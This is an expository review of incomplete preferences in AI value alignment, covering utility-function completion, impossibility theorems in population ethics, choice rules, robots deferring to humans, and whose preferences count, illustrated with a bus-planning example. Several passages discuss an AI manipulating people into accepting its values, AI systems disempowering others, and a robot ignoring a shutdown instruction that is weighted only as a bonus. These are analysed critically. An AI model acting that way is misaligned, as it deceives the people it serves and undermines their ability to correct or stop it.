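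The agenda covers only one person's preferences. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers adding different people's utility functions, weighted by intensity. One problem he sees is that many preferences are about other people's lives, such as which religious beliefs they should hold.

### A new plan breaks the tie

In July 2019, Armstrong published a simple way to turn an incomplete ranking into a utility function. If the ranking consists of separate chains, the method gives the options in each chain utilities spaced two points apart and centred on zero.

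Suppose a resident prefers one bus plan to another only when it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. She prefers A to C and B to D, and has no other preferences among the four. If each plan's utility is the number of plans ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, A and B each get 1, while C and D each get −1. The bus company then offers A+, which is plan A with quieter engines. She prefers A+ to A and C, so A+, A and C get 2, 0 and −2. B still has 1, so it now ranks above A, although she still has no preference between them.

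This happens because the centring makes the average plan in one chain exactly as good as the average plan in the other, so adding a plan at the top of a chain lowers the utility of the other plans in that chain.

A commenter on the post found the same problem with two chains of possible worlds. He added two near-copies of one world, each differing from it by the position of a single atom, and reversed the ranking of the two chains' best worlds. Armstrong replied that such tiny preferences belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight.

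That doesn't work for the buses. Suppose "A+ is better than A" is a separate preference with a weight of 0.1, which adds 0.1 to A+ and takes 0.1 from A. The main ranking gives A a score of 1, but it doesn't include A+, so A+ gets zero from it. The totals are 0.1 for A+ and 0.9 for A, so the better plan scores far lower.

Armstrong soon concluded that normalising and adding "fails". In *Toy model piece #5*, he describes a person who prefers A to B, prefers both to C, and also prefers B to D and E. If each comparison adds half a point to the preferred option's score and subtracts half a point from the other's, A and B tie at one point. If the person also prefers B to a sixth option, F, then B scores higher than A, even though the person prefers A to B.

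His repair treats each comparison as a target distance between two options, equal to the comparison's weight. The final function is the one that comes closest to all the targets, measured by weighted squared errors. This works for options that comparisons link together, directly or through other options. But no comparison fixes the position of one unlinked group relative to another, so Armstrong again gives each group the same average. (*Toy model piece #4*, from the same day, defines only the differences within a chain.)

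The table shows what happens to the buses. The last column uses a weight of 1 for the preferences for A over C and B over D, and 0.1 for the preference for A+ over A.

| Plan | Even spacing, before A+ | Even spacing, with A+ | Later method, with A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | – | 2 | 0.4 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 | −2 | −0.7 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The later method also ties A and B before A+ is added, but ranks B above both afterwards. Even a barely better copy of A breaks the tie, because as the weight of the new preference approaches zero, A approaches 1/3 and B stays at 1/2.

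Other steps in the agenda might fix this. When extending the preferences, a machine-learning system could classify A and A+ as nearly the same and count them as one plan for the centring. The resident could also supply a comparison that links the chains. If she prefers A to D with a weight of 1, A and B tie whether or not A+ is available. With a weight of 1.2, A beats B by 0.2. But the result then depends on exactly how strongly she prefers A to D, and she began with no preference between them.

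Meta-preferences could help too. In a later example, Armstrong imagines a robot that sorts objects into bins. The centring gives objects on a conveyor belt values that he admits look unjustified, and one of the robot's meta-preferences then removes those values. Similarly, the resident might object to a new plan changing the order of two old ones. Giving the new comparison less weight wouldn't satisfy her, so her objection would have to change the method. The agenda allows this, but someone has to notice the problem first.

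### Objections to the agenda

Another commenter imagined one preference about good worlds (once everyone's needs are met, more social connection is better) and one about bad worlds (in extreme poverty, a safety net is better). Giving both sets of worlds the same average utility makes the good worlds no better overall than the bad ones. Armstrong replied that a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse, would connect the two sets. This works only if someone supplies every important preference of this kind.

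A third objection was that nobody knows how to extend a preference for positive conscious experiences to every physical system, because nobody can tell which systems have such experiences. Armstrong thought this problem belonged to an earlier stage, which connects people's concepts to the world, but agreed that machine learning couldn't yet make that connection. He added that completing partial preferences before combining them may be unnecessary.

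The agenda also suggests that an AI system might subtly manipulate people into accepting the finished function, since people tend to reject values that others impose on them. A commenter asked why people shouldn't be free to change the function, and warned that they would trust the system less if they discovered the manipulation. This objection is stronger if the function contains invented comparisons. An arbitrary choice about centring could then lead the system to persuade the resident to prefer B to A, which is close to the manipulation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fear.

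*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues more broadly that the agenda relies on too many hand-designed parts, when large models and more computing power might do better. It also argues that much of the difficulty is hidden in the step of extracting partial preferences, and that people often endorse principles for revising their values that would be disastrous in practice. The last point is a problem for anyone who relies on meta-preferences to correct mistakes.

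Armstrong later worked on how to extend concepts to new situations. In AXRP's *18 – Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he says that people's values clearly aren't pieces of a single, well-defined utility function. He describes an AI system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them. When it discovers that the smile and the word can appear separately, it generates several candidate rewards instead of settling on one.

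### Principles that can't all be kept

The resident has too few comparisons to determine a utility function, but people can also have too many for any utility function to satisfy. Eckersley (2019) argues from the second kind of case, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have a utility function.

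His main examples come from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing that plausible principles in this field conflict. One of them can be illustrated with four populations, where any welfare above zero means a life worth living:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| W | 100 people at welfare 90 |
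| X | 100 people at 91 and 10,000 at 1 |
| Y | 10,100 people at 2 |
| Z | 10,100 people at 3 |

The theorem uses four principles:

- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a population worse. X is therefore at least as good as W.
- **Inequality aversion:** if a well-off group is joined by enough badly off people, an equal population of the same total size, with welfare somewhere between the two groups' levels, is at least as good. If 10,000 is enough, Y is at least as good as X.
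- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two equal populations are the same size, the one with higher welfare is better. Z is therefore better than Y.
- **Quality:** some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. If W is such a population, it is at least as good as Z.

Together, these imply that W is better than itself. No complete ranking can satisfy all four principles, so every utility function breaks at least one. Maximising total welfare ranks Z (30,300) above W (9,000), which breaks the quality principle. Maximising the average breaks dominance addition, because the average falls from 90 in W to about 1.9 in X.

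Eckersley argues that learning the function from people's judgments doesn't avoid the conflict if the result is still a complete ranking. A weighted sum of total and average welfare, the kind of compromise Armstrong favours, doesn't avoid it either. Weights that seem sensible for today's population could make the average almost irrelevant if the population became much larger. Eckersley accepts that some philosophers would give up one of the principles, but thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into an AI system while people disagree so much about it.

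### Leaving two principles uncertain

Eckersley first proposes making the objective a partial order, which can leave two outcomes unranked. A principle is then "uncertainly satisfied" if the objective leaves a pair unranked that the principle would rank, rather than ranking it the opposite way.

At least two principles in the cycle must be uncertain. Suppose the objective follows the first three principles and leaves only W and Z unranked. Then X is at least as good as W, Y is at least as good as X, and Z is better than Y. By transitivity, Z is better than W, which violates the quality principle outright. The same argument applies if any other principle in the cycle is the only uncertain one. Leaving X and Y unranked as well as W and Z is enough here, because no chain then connects either pair.

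The proof doesn't show which two of the four principles to weaken, and there are six possible pairs. The partial order also discards a judgment here, because someone who firmly accepts all four principles does compare W with Z. This problem doesn't arise for the buses, since the resident never compared A with B and leaving them unranked is faithful to her view.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every conflict between values. The bus features conflict, but dominance never creates a cycle, so the town can complete its ranking without reversing any comparison. Majority votes on plans J, K and L do create a cycle, so if the council treats each majority verdict as a principle, it has to leave at least two of the three verdicts uncertain.

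### Probabilities over full rankings

Eckersley's second proposal keeps complete rankings but puts probabilities on them. For any two outcomes, the system assigns a probability that the first is better, and a cycle limits how confident it can be. Every complete ranking of the four populations violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle must add up to at least 100%. At least one of these probabilities is therefore 25% or higher. For a cycle of *n* principles, at least one is 1/*n* or higher.

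Developers can use this to check a learned model. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of the four comparisons, the chances of a violation add up to only 40%. No set of probabilities over full rankings could produce those numbers, so the model is inconsistent.

Eckersley considers probabilities more flexible than a partial order because they allow more rules for deciding what to do. For example, a system could act only when one option is likely enough to be the best.

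### Does uncertainty make AI systems safer?

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about powerful AI systems. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that systems certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, because they might get in the way. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that systems with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

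He proves neither claim, and the exception in the second could cover a very important case. If someone switches off a system unsure whether to pursue coverage or frequency, it can pursue neither, so anyone who can switch it off threatens every objective it might have.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences and can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to her. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain of her utility function, deferring is never its best choice. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that ignored its uncertainty never deferred, while versions that tracked it sometimes did.

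They then consider someone with two utility functions who has to choose between options she can't compare, and they assume she weights the two functions slightly differently each time. A resident torn between coverage and frequency might therefore choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday, though she would always choose A+ over A. A robot that assumes she has one utility function would interpret her switching between A and B as error, and if it were certain of its estimate of that function, it wouldn't defer to her.

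Letting her report that A and B are incomparable solves this problem. If she makes no other mistakes, no action available to the robot scores higher than deferring does on both of her utility functions. But if she makes other mistakes and the robot is certain of both functions, deferring is again a bad choice, so incomplete preferences don't remove the need for uncertainty about the functions. The result fits Eckersley's second conjecture, but it covers only a single decision to defer, not whether a powerful system would seek control.

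### Is being torn a kind of uncertainty?

Suppose a system has three candidate utility functions for the torn resident, one for each of the three sets of weights used earlier to illustrate Broome's view of vagueness.

If the system treats these as equally likely guesses about the resident's true function, the expected scores are 2.0 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.24 for A+. It would pick A+ over B because of the quieter engines, although she says the engines don't settle the matter. If the system instead ranks two plans only when all three functions agree, it leaves B unranked against both A and A+, as she does.

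*AI Agents and Hard Choices* proposes the second approach, using a group of reward models that have slightly different weights and must all agree. The proposal is conceptual and untested. The paper points out that evenly split probabilities can reflect ignorance or a tie, so they can't identify a hard choice. It gives the example of ethicists who are certain, and agree, that no single set of weights is correct. These ethicists would still find some choices hard, even though they have nothing left to be uncertain about.

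Assigning probabilities to the possible completions can also recreate the problem with Armstrong's chains. *Ensemble prospectism* (Kaivanto 2017) studies all the coherent completions of a ranking like the one in which A+ beats A and B is unranked against both. Without ties, that ranking has three completions, with B first, second or last, and B beats A in two of them. A system that considered the three equally likely would be two-thirds confident that B is better than A, whereas it would have been one-half confident before A+ was added.

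Assigning probabilities to the candidate utility functions is appropriate when the council hasn't asked her, because her answers can show which function is right. If she is torn, it is better to treat the functions as a set and require them to agree.

### What completion is good for

A completed utility function lets a machine choose among next year's plans without another survey. Leaving A and B unranked only postpones the weighing of values, as Spizzirri objects, but the delay can be useful because the council can consult residents about A and B when the choice comes up.

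The form of the function matters too. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) criticises weighted sums because they let enough helpfulness offset a severe safety violation, and because no choice of weights selects certain compromises. Suppose plan M scores 1.9 on both coverage and frequency and is as quiet as A and B. Neither A nor B dominates M, but for any weights on coverage and frequency, A or B has a weighted average of at least 2, which beats M's 1.9.

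Some utility functions avoid this limitation of weighted sums. Armstrong suggests combining some preferences with a "smooth minimum", which depends mostly on the lowest score but still rises when the others improve. A smooth minimum of coverage and frequency can rank M above both A and B. The council would still have to explain why it chose that formula, since dominance doesn't rank M against A or B.

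A completed function is reasonable for a bus timetable that the town can revise next year. The council should keep the partial ranking alongside it and mark the comparisons that the completion added, because nobody could identify them from the scores alone. It should also test the function by adding a plan like A+ and checking whether the order of A and B changes.

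## How can a machine act when its objective leaves options unranked?

A council that leaves its ranking incomplete can give the machine several utility functions and have it rank two plans only when every function orders them the same way. The machine then also needs a choice rule for deciding what to do when the functions order the plans differently.

The table scores five plans under the three sets of weights used earlier to illustrate Broome's view of vagueness. M is the compromise plan that scores 1.9 on both coverage and frequency and is as quiet as A and B.

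| Weights (coverage, frequency, quiet) | A | B | M | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.92 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.92 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A, B and M rank above C and D in every row, but the order of A, B and M varies from row to row.

### Choice rules

The most permissive rule lets the machine take any maximal option. That allows A, B or M, because no plan beats any of them in every row.

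The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which an option must be best according to at least one function in the set. A and B pass, but M is never best, so the machine can't choose it. Excluding M makes sense if the three rows are guesses about the correct weights, because M isn't best under any guess, but it makes less sense if the rows represent residents with different priorities. M could then be a reasonable compromise, because it never scores below 1.92, whereas A and B each fall to 1.8 in one row.

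The two rules agree if the town can also split the year between A and B and cares only about the average score. The split scores 2.0 in every row, so it beats M, and M is no longer maximal.

The economist Truman Bewley suggested keeping the status quo unless another option ranks above it. A town that runs D would switch to A, B or M, but would need another rule to choose among them. A town that runs B would keep it even if the bus company offered A+, the version of A with quieter engines, because A+ and B are unranked. Two towns with identical residents could run different plans indefinitely because they started with different ones.

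The machine could also pick at random among the maximal plans, or ask a person to choose.

Maximality can fail if the town's ranking isn't transitive, which can happen when the town overrules a few objectors. Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) proposes a rule for such cases, Strong Maximality, which always leaves at least one option if the ranking meets Suzumura's condition on cycles.

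Unranked options also need care when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the bus company tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed bids contains A and which contains B, then adds quieter engines to the first bid. The machine has to pick a bid without opening either. Depending on the coin, it is choosing either between A+ and B or between B+ (B with quieter engines) and A. Both pairs are unranked, so a machine that considers each result separately could pick either bid.

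But the first bid offers a better version of each plan, with the same chances. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that in such cases it is irrational not to prefer the first bid. The machine will prefer it if it compares the bids' expected scores, because the first bid's is higher in every row.

### Swapping down to a worse plan

Choosing any maximal option can also go wrong over a series of choices. In the earlier example, the town swaps A+ for B and then B for A. It ends up with a plan it ranks below the one it started with, although neither swap is to a plan it ranks lower. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could profit from such swaps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases to argue that rationality requires complete preferences.

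The machine doesn't have to accept the second swap. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. A machine that had given up A+ would refuse A. This refusal leaves the town no worse off by its own ranking, because the town doesn't prefer A to B.

The post shows that this policy can't force the machine to take the worse of two options if the machine's preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the policy rules out one option because it is worse than A+, and the only other option is worse still. By transitivity, both are worse than A+, so a machine that planned ahead would have kept A+.

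Gustafsson objects that the policy treats a sunk cost as a reason. Once A+ is gone, only the options still available should matter, and the town has no preference between A and B. On this view, the mistake was making the first swap, which a cautious machine would refuse because it could lead to something worse than A+ but not to anything better.

Gustafsson then describes a series of offers that exploits this caution. In a bus version, the town runs A+, and the machine knows that the company will make up to four offers, stopping once the machine accepts one:

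1. a version of A with engines halfway between those of A and A+
2. A itself
3. B+
4. B

The machine reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would choose between B and keeping A+. These are unranked, so it might accept B. Refusing B+ at the third offer could therefore lead to B, which is worse, but not to anything better, so it would accept B+. At the second offer, it would be choosing between A and B+, which are also unranked, so it might take A. Refusing the halfway version at the first offer could therefore lead to A, which is worse, but not to anything better. The machine accepts the first offer, although it could have kept A+ by refusing all four.

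The refusal policy prevents this. A machine that has refused B+ won't accept B, so it can turn down all four offers and keep A+. The dispute is therefore about whether past refusals may affect later choices. Gustafsson's objection is less persuasive for a machine that works for a town, because residents who remember the quieter buses have a reason to object to A, and the council can have the policy programmed in.

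The policy can leave the machine with no permitted option. If the machine swaps A+ for B and a driver shortage then unexpectedly leaves only A and C, the policy forbids both because they are worse than A+. The policy needs an exception that lets the machine take A.

The policy also makes the machine act as if it had preferences that the town doesn't have. After giving up A+, it always chooses B over A, but if it had given up B+ instead, it would always choose A over B. As it turns down more options, it may treat more and more unranked pairs as ranked, an effect some writers call "trammelling".

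*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a formal rule that avoids foreseeable losses by having the machine compare whole plans instead of single swaps. A commenter on the post objected that this merely moves the trammelling to the start. That is a minor problem for buses, since the town has to run some timetable. It is more serious if developers leave gaps in a system's preferences on purpose, for example so that it doesn't care whether someone switches it off.

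### Recognising a hard choice

A machine that asks people only about hard choices has to recognise them. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang argues that neither of the two standard ways of pursuing several goals at once lets a machine do this.

The first approach is to maximise a weighted sum, which always produces a winner or an exact tie. Self-driving cars typically choose a path by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and other goals. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of who should bear the risk.

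The other is Pareto optimisation, which keeps every option that no other option dominates. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other if cake has any value, but the choice isn't hard. Pareto optimisation also keeps options that a person considers exactly equal, so the resulting set doesn't show which choices are hard.

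Both problems come from the range of weights that the method accepts. A weighted sum accepts one set of weights, while Pareto optimisation in effect accepts all of them. Wang's proposed group of reward models accepts a limited range, so it can flag A against B without flagging the Holocaust against cake, but someone still has to choose that range.

Language models can already flag a choice as hard and generate an explanation. Wang replies that the models are predicting text, not weighing goals of their own. That may not matter to a council that only wants a warning when residents would find a choice hard. Wang's more practical doubt is whether the predictions would be accurate, because data on people's choices rarely distinguishes incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. The kidney surveys had the same problem.

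### Handing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that a machine should stop at a hard choice and wait for human input. Chang doesn't object to machines making other decisions, and points out that algorithms already decide which news people see and who qualifies for a mortgage.

Chang calls a choice hard when the options are on a par, and thinks a person should then commit to one of them. If the options are instead incomparable, or the choice is merely uncertain or vague, nothing about how they compare counts against tossing a coin. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives Chang's example of choosing a partner, in which committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend your life with. A machine might predict that you would choose Harry, but Chang argues that unless you actually commit, its values and yours will diverge.

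The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the publicly funded project Chang now leads on how AI systems should handle such choices. Chang concedes in the interview with Cherwell that the fix will be expensive.

The proposal suits personal decisions better than public ones. If you are choosing between two careers, the machine should clearly ask you. But a bus controller's commitment to coverage doesn't bind the commuters. And if the town ranks one plan above another only when everyone agrees, A and B are incomparable, so on Chang's account the machine may toss a coin.

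Wang notes that people have long relied on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices, and thinks Chang doesn't explain why AI should have to recognise them. Wang supplies the best reason, which is that AI systems do a wider range of tasks with less supervision. Wang also thinks a coin toss is fine when little is at stake, such as in a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Some decisions leave no time to ask a person. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be pointless and possibly dangerous.

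### Letting the machine decide

When there is no time to ask and a coin toss seems inappropriate, the machine could try to resolve the choice itself. It would have to deliberate until it preferred one option, which means changing its own objective. Wang distinguishes this from picking. A machine that tosses a coin between A and B has picked one but still prefers neither.

People revise their goals when they rethink their priorities. Some AI systems can adjust their own reward functions, but only within a framework their designers have set. Wang knows of no technology that lets them revise their goals as freely as people do.

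Building such a system may be unwise even if it becomes possible. A machine that can revise its goals could adopt bad ones, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves. However, Wang suggests that a coin toss makes an agent less responsible for the result, so anyone who wants to hold AI systems accountable has a reason to let them resolve hard choices. Wang admits that most philosophers doubt AI systems can be accountable, and doesn't reach a verdict.

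For the bus town, the argument against letting the machine form its own preference seems stronger. The council can be accountable for a coin toss if it decided in advance that the machine should use one. A machine that came to prefer coverage would be settling a dispute between pensioners and commuters that neither group asked it to settle.

### A robot that can ask first

Benavoli and colleagues study an assistance game in which a person first tells a robot how she ranks some options. The robot then suggests a replacement for the status quo. It can impose the replacement without asking or defer to her, in which case she accepts it only if she judges it better than the status quo.

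If she has two utility functions, every action has two payoffs. Suppose her functions are the scores for coverage and frequency. The next table shows the payoffs for two suggestions, assuming the robot knows both functions. J is the plan from the voting example that scores 3 on coverage and 2 on frequency.

| Status quo | Suggestion | Impose | Do nothing | Defer, no mistakes | Defer, wrong 10% of the time |
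|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | J | (3, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (2.9, 1.9) |
| B | A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1.2, 2.8) |

J is better than C on both features. If she never makes mistakes, deferring to her is as good as imposing J. If she is wrong 10% of the time, imposing J is better on both features, so the robot shouldn't defer.

In the second row, she keeps B because A isn't better. Even if she makes no mistakes, neither deferring nor imposing A has the higher payoff on both features. So although no action beats deferring, the robot doesn't have to defer. Under maximality, it may impose A without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable, but that is an extra rule that doesn't follow from the payoffs.

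The choice rule matters even more if she makes mistakes. Deferring then has a payoff of (1.2, 2.8). Maximality allows it because no other action is better on both features, but Levi's rule, applied to these two functions, excludes it because it isn't best on either feature. A developer who wants the robot to ask in such cases should program it to do so directly.

Uncertainty gives the robot a stronger reason to ask. Suppose a new route is equally likely to raise both scores by one point or lower both by one. Imposing the route and doing nothing both have an average gain of zero. A person who can tell which kind of route it is will accept only a good one, so deferring to her gains 0.5 on each score on average. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the average gain is still 0.4.

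These results assume that the robot and the person share the same beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can fail when their beliefs differ, for example if the robot expects the route to attract passengers and the person doesn't. The game also includes only one person, so it doesn't show which resident the robot should ask.

Benavoli and colleagues give an instruction to shut down strict priority over every task, much as one resident puts coverage ahead of frequency. If obeying it were worth a fixed bonus instead, a robot with enough tasks left could score higher by ignoring it. They think strict priority works here because the instruction is clear. A strict rule against killing, taken literally, could stop a robot from driving at all, since any trip risks a fatal accident.

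### Too many questions

How often the machine has to ask depends on the range of weights that the council accepts. Suppose the machine compares pairs of plans whose differences in coverage and frequency are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The share of pairs it can't rank is then:

| Accepted weights on coverage | Pairs left unranked |
|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 6% |
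| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 24% |
| 0 to 1 (dominance) | 50% |

With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, a machine that made 1,000 comparisons a day would send the council about 130 questions each day. More features would mean more questions. With ten independent features, dominance would leave 511 of every 512 pairs unranked.

In the new-route example, the robot should stop asking an error-prone person once the penalty per question exceeds 0.4 points. Benavoli and colleagues find that if there is any penalty for asking, a robot that is certain of a person's preferences never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for asking. But questions do take up residents' time, and people who face 130 a day may start approving whatever the machine suggests.

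The council could have the machine ask only about choices where a lot is at stake. A and B differ by two points on both coverage and frequency, so the choice between them may warrant a meeting. If two plans differ by a tenth of a point each way, the machine can pick one at random. This rule uses Flanigan and Si's distinction between conflict and indifference. Without asking the council, the machine would still make many small decisions that add up, such as cutting one bus a month from the same route.

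### Defaults and tie-breakers

Any rule that the machine uses without asking can favour someone. If the machine keeps the status quo, a bus company that gets B adopted as a "trial" has a good chance of making B permanent, since even A+ can't replace it. Benavoli and colleagues' game has a similar bias, because the person keeps the status quo whenever she can't rank the suggestion against it.

A tie-breaker can work like a hidden weight. Suppose the machine finds the maximal plans and then picks the cheapest. If wide coverage usually costs more, the machine will settle most of the unranked choices in favour of commuters, although the stated objective doesn't favour them. Cost may be a good reason to choose a plan, but if so, the council should list it as a feature so that residents can argue about how much it counts.

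Even random choice can be manipulated. If the company submits A in three colours and B in one, and the machine gives all four entries an equal chance, A wins 75% of the time. The machine should choose randomly between A and B first and then choose the colour, so someone has to decide which plans count as the same.

The council can check for hidden weights by looking only at unranked pairs in which one plan has better coverage and the other has better frequency. If the machine is supposed to choose by a fair coin toss, it should pick the plan with better coverage about half the time. If it picked that plan in 70 of 100 cases, the council should investigate, because a fair coin would favour coverage at least that often in only about one in 25,000 sets of 100 tosses.

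## Who decides which people and which features count?

Every method for recording and combining preferences starts from a list of people and a list of features, and will produce a result from whatever lists the council supplies. So an audit can show whether the machine ranks coverage above frequency, but not whether the council asked the right people about the right features.

Leaving out a feature can eliminate a plan. J, K and L, the three plans that produced a voting cycle, score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on coverage, frequency and quiet, so none of them dominates another. The next table shows what happens if the council drops one feature.

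| Feature left out | New comparison | Plan ruled out | Whose favourite it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | J above L | L | riverside residents |
| Frequency | L above K | K | commuters |
| Coverage | K above J | J | pensioners |

If the council's survey leaves out quiet, riverside residents lose their favourite plan even if the council surveys all of them. They care only about quiet, so a questionnaire about coverage and frequency would record them as indifferent. If the council asked them to rank whole plans instead, they could still stop plan J from ranking above plan L under the unanimity rule.

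Adding a feature can keep a plan from being dominated. A dominates C on the original three features, but not if the council adds the fare and C is cheaper. The fare is a sensible feature to include, but a bus company that wanted to keep C under consideration could get the same result by adding a trivial one, such as seat colour.

The list of people can also change the result. Suppose the council splits commuters into morning and evening commuters and gives each group one vote. Before the split, A and B tied, with one group preferring each and riverside residents indifferent. After it, B wins by two votes to one, although the residents and their preferences are the same. The split doesn't affect the unanimity rule, because both commuter groups have the same preferences. Counting residents instead of groups also prevents the problem.

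Baum (2020) compares such effects to gerrymandering, where politicians redraw voting districts to help their own party, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Changing the population itself has a similar effect, and Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* gives fertility policy and genocide as extreme examples. In the bus town, a property developer could change the population legally by building flats for commuters.

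Baum argues that designers must settle whose views count before a system starts learning from anyone, so they can't "let the AI figure it out". Countries face the same problem when they decide who may vote on voting rights. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* puts identifying the people a system serves before its technical design, and holds that technical considerations alone can't determine who those people are.

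### Grounds for including someone

One reason to count people is that the decision affects them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* uses "stakeholders" in this broad sense, which can include the whole public. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. They may want to go faster, but the extra pollution would affect everyone else. According to a study Baum cites, how such a car is programmed can change its energy efficiency by 13%.

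Future people are especially hard to include. A tram line could affect residents for a century, but most of them can't answer a survey yet. The council could rely on the living to care about them, but how much they care depends heavily on how researchers ask. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the rate at which people discounted future gains and losses ran from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. The council could instead appoint someone to speak for future residents, but it would have to choose that person and decide how many votes she gets. Since future people could vastly outnumber the living, her votes could determine the result.

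Membership gives a much clearer list, such as everyone on the town's electoral roll. But it leaves out a nurse who lives in the next village and changes buses in town twice a day, while including a resident who never leaves the house. The problem is larger for AI systems that operate across borders. Gabriel doubts that each society's own principles are enough for such systems. Some societies' practices are oppressive, and a system built to one country's standards may affect people in another.

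Expertise is one reason to let someone act on other people's behalf. The law imposes duties of loyalty and care on doctors and financial advisers because their clients can't be expected to master medicine or finance. An acoustic engineer can tell the council how loud a bus will be at a bedroom window, but she has no special authority on how much a quiet night is worth compared with a shorter wait for the bus. A harder case is a pensioner who wants a stop outside her door when her doctor thinks the walk would do her good. Lawyers distinguish an obedience model, under which the expert follows instructions, from a best-interests model, which gives the expert more discretion. Expertise can also be a reason to give ordinary residents a say, because the people most affected by a harm tend to know more about it, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out.

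Letting people include themselves by agreeing to use a system may not avoid these judgments. Most users don't read the contracts they sign, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* warns that a system trained to maximise clicks can learn to present choices in ways that get uninformed consent. Children are a hard case because others usually consent for them. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and thinks that leaving children out may not matter much if their parents are included. That seems too optimistic for a twelve-year-old who takes the bus to school but whose parents drive. Consent also leaves out riverside residents who never ride the bus but hear it every night.

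For the bus town, being affected is the most defensible of these grounds, because each of the others can exclude someone who is made worse off. But the council would still have to decide how much weight to give each person.

### How much should each person count?

The obvious default is to give everyone's preferences equal weight. Social choice theorists call this anonymity: only the preferences matter, not who holds them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* questions whether anonymity is the right test for AI systems, because a system that ignores everybody passes it, and because it rules out giving more weight to people with more at stake, such as a pensioner who has no other way to reach the hospital.

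Fiduciary law sets a weaker standard. Trustees and company directors who serve several people must be impartial, but they may give some people's interests more weight as long as self-interest and favouritism play no part. Under this standard, a council could give the pensioner extra weight for a stated reason, though it would be hard to prove that favouritism had no influence.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* proposes settling the weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council advised by experts. Someone would then have to choose the council's members, and someone would have to choose that person. In practice this regress stops at an existing institution, such as the elected town council. Gabriel thinks voting has an advantage even if its results are imperfect, because people have actually endorsed a principle, which makes it binding in a way that a good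 argument alone doesn't.

Counting individuals would be especially difficult if AI systems ever deserved a say. They can be copied in large numbers, so they could outvote humans much as the divided commuters outvoted the pensioners. Baum doesn't think this is a good enough reason to exclude them, and compares excluding them for this reason to white South Africans denying the vote to a black majority.

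### Who chooses the features?

Even studies that choose their participants carefully often choose the features in advance. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness of chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did.

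The researchers then trained language models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and those trained on white participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants'. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. But the scores came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, whose scoring may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'.

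How the researchers processed the ratings had larger effects. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority's rating of each answer. Agreement within each group was also fairly low, at 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a council recruiting a balanced panel shouldn't assume that one pensioner represents the others.

Participants couldn't add their own features. Someone who thought a chatbot should above all be candid could express that only under helpfulness, if at all.

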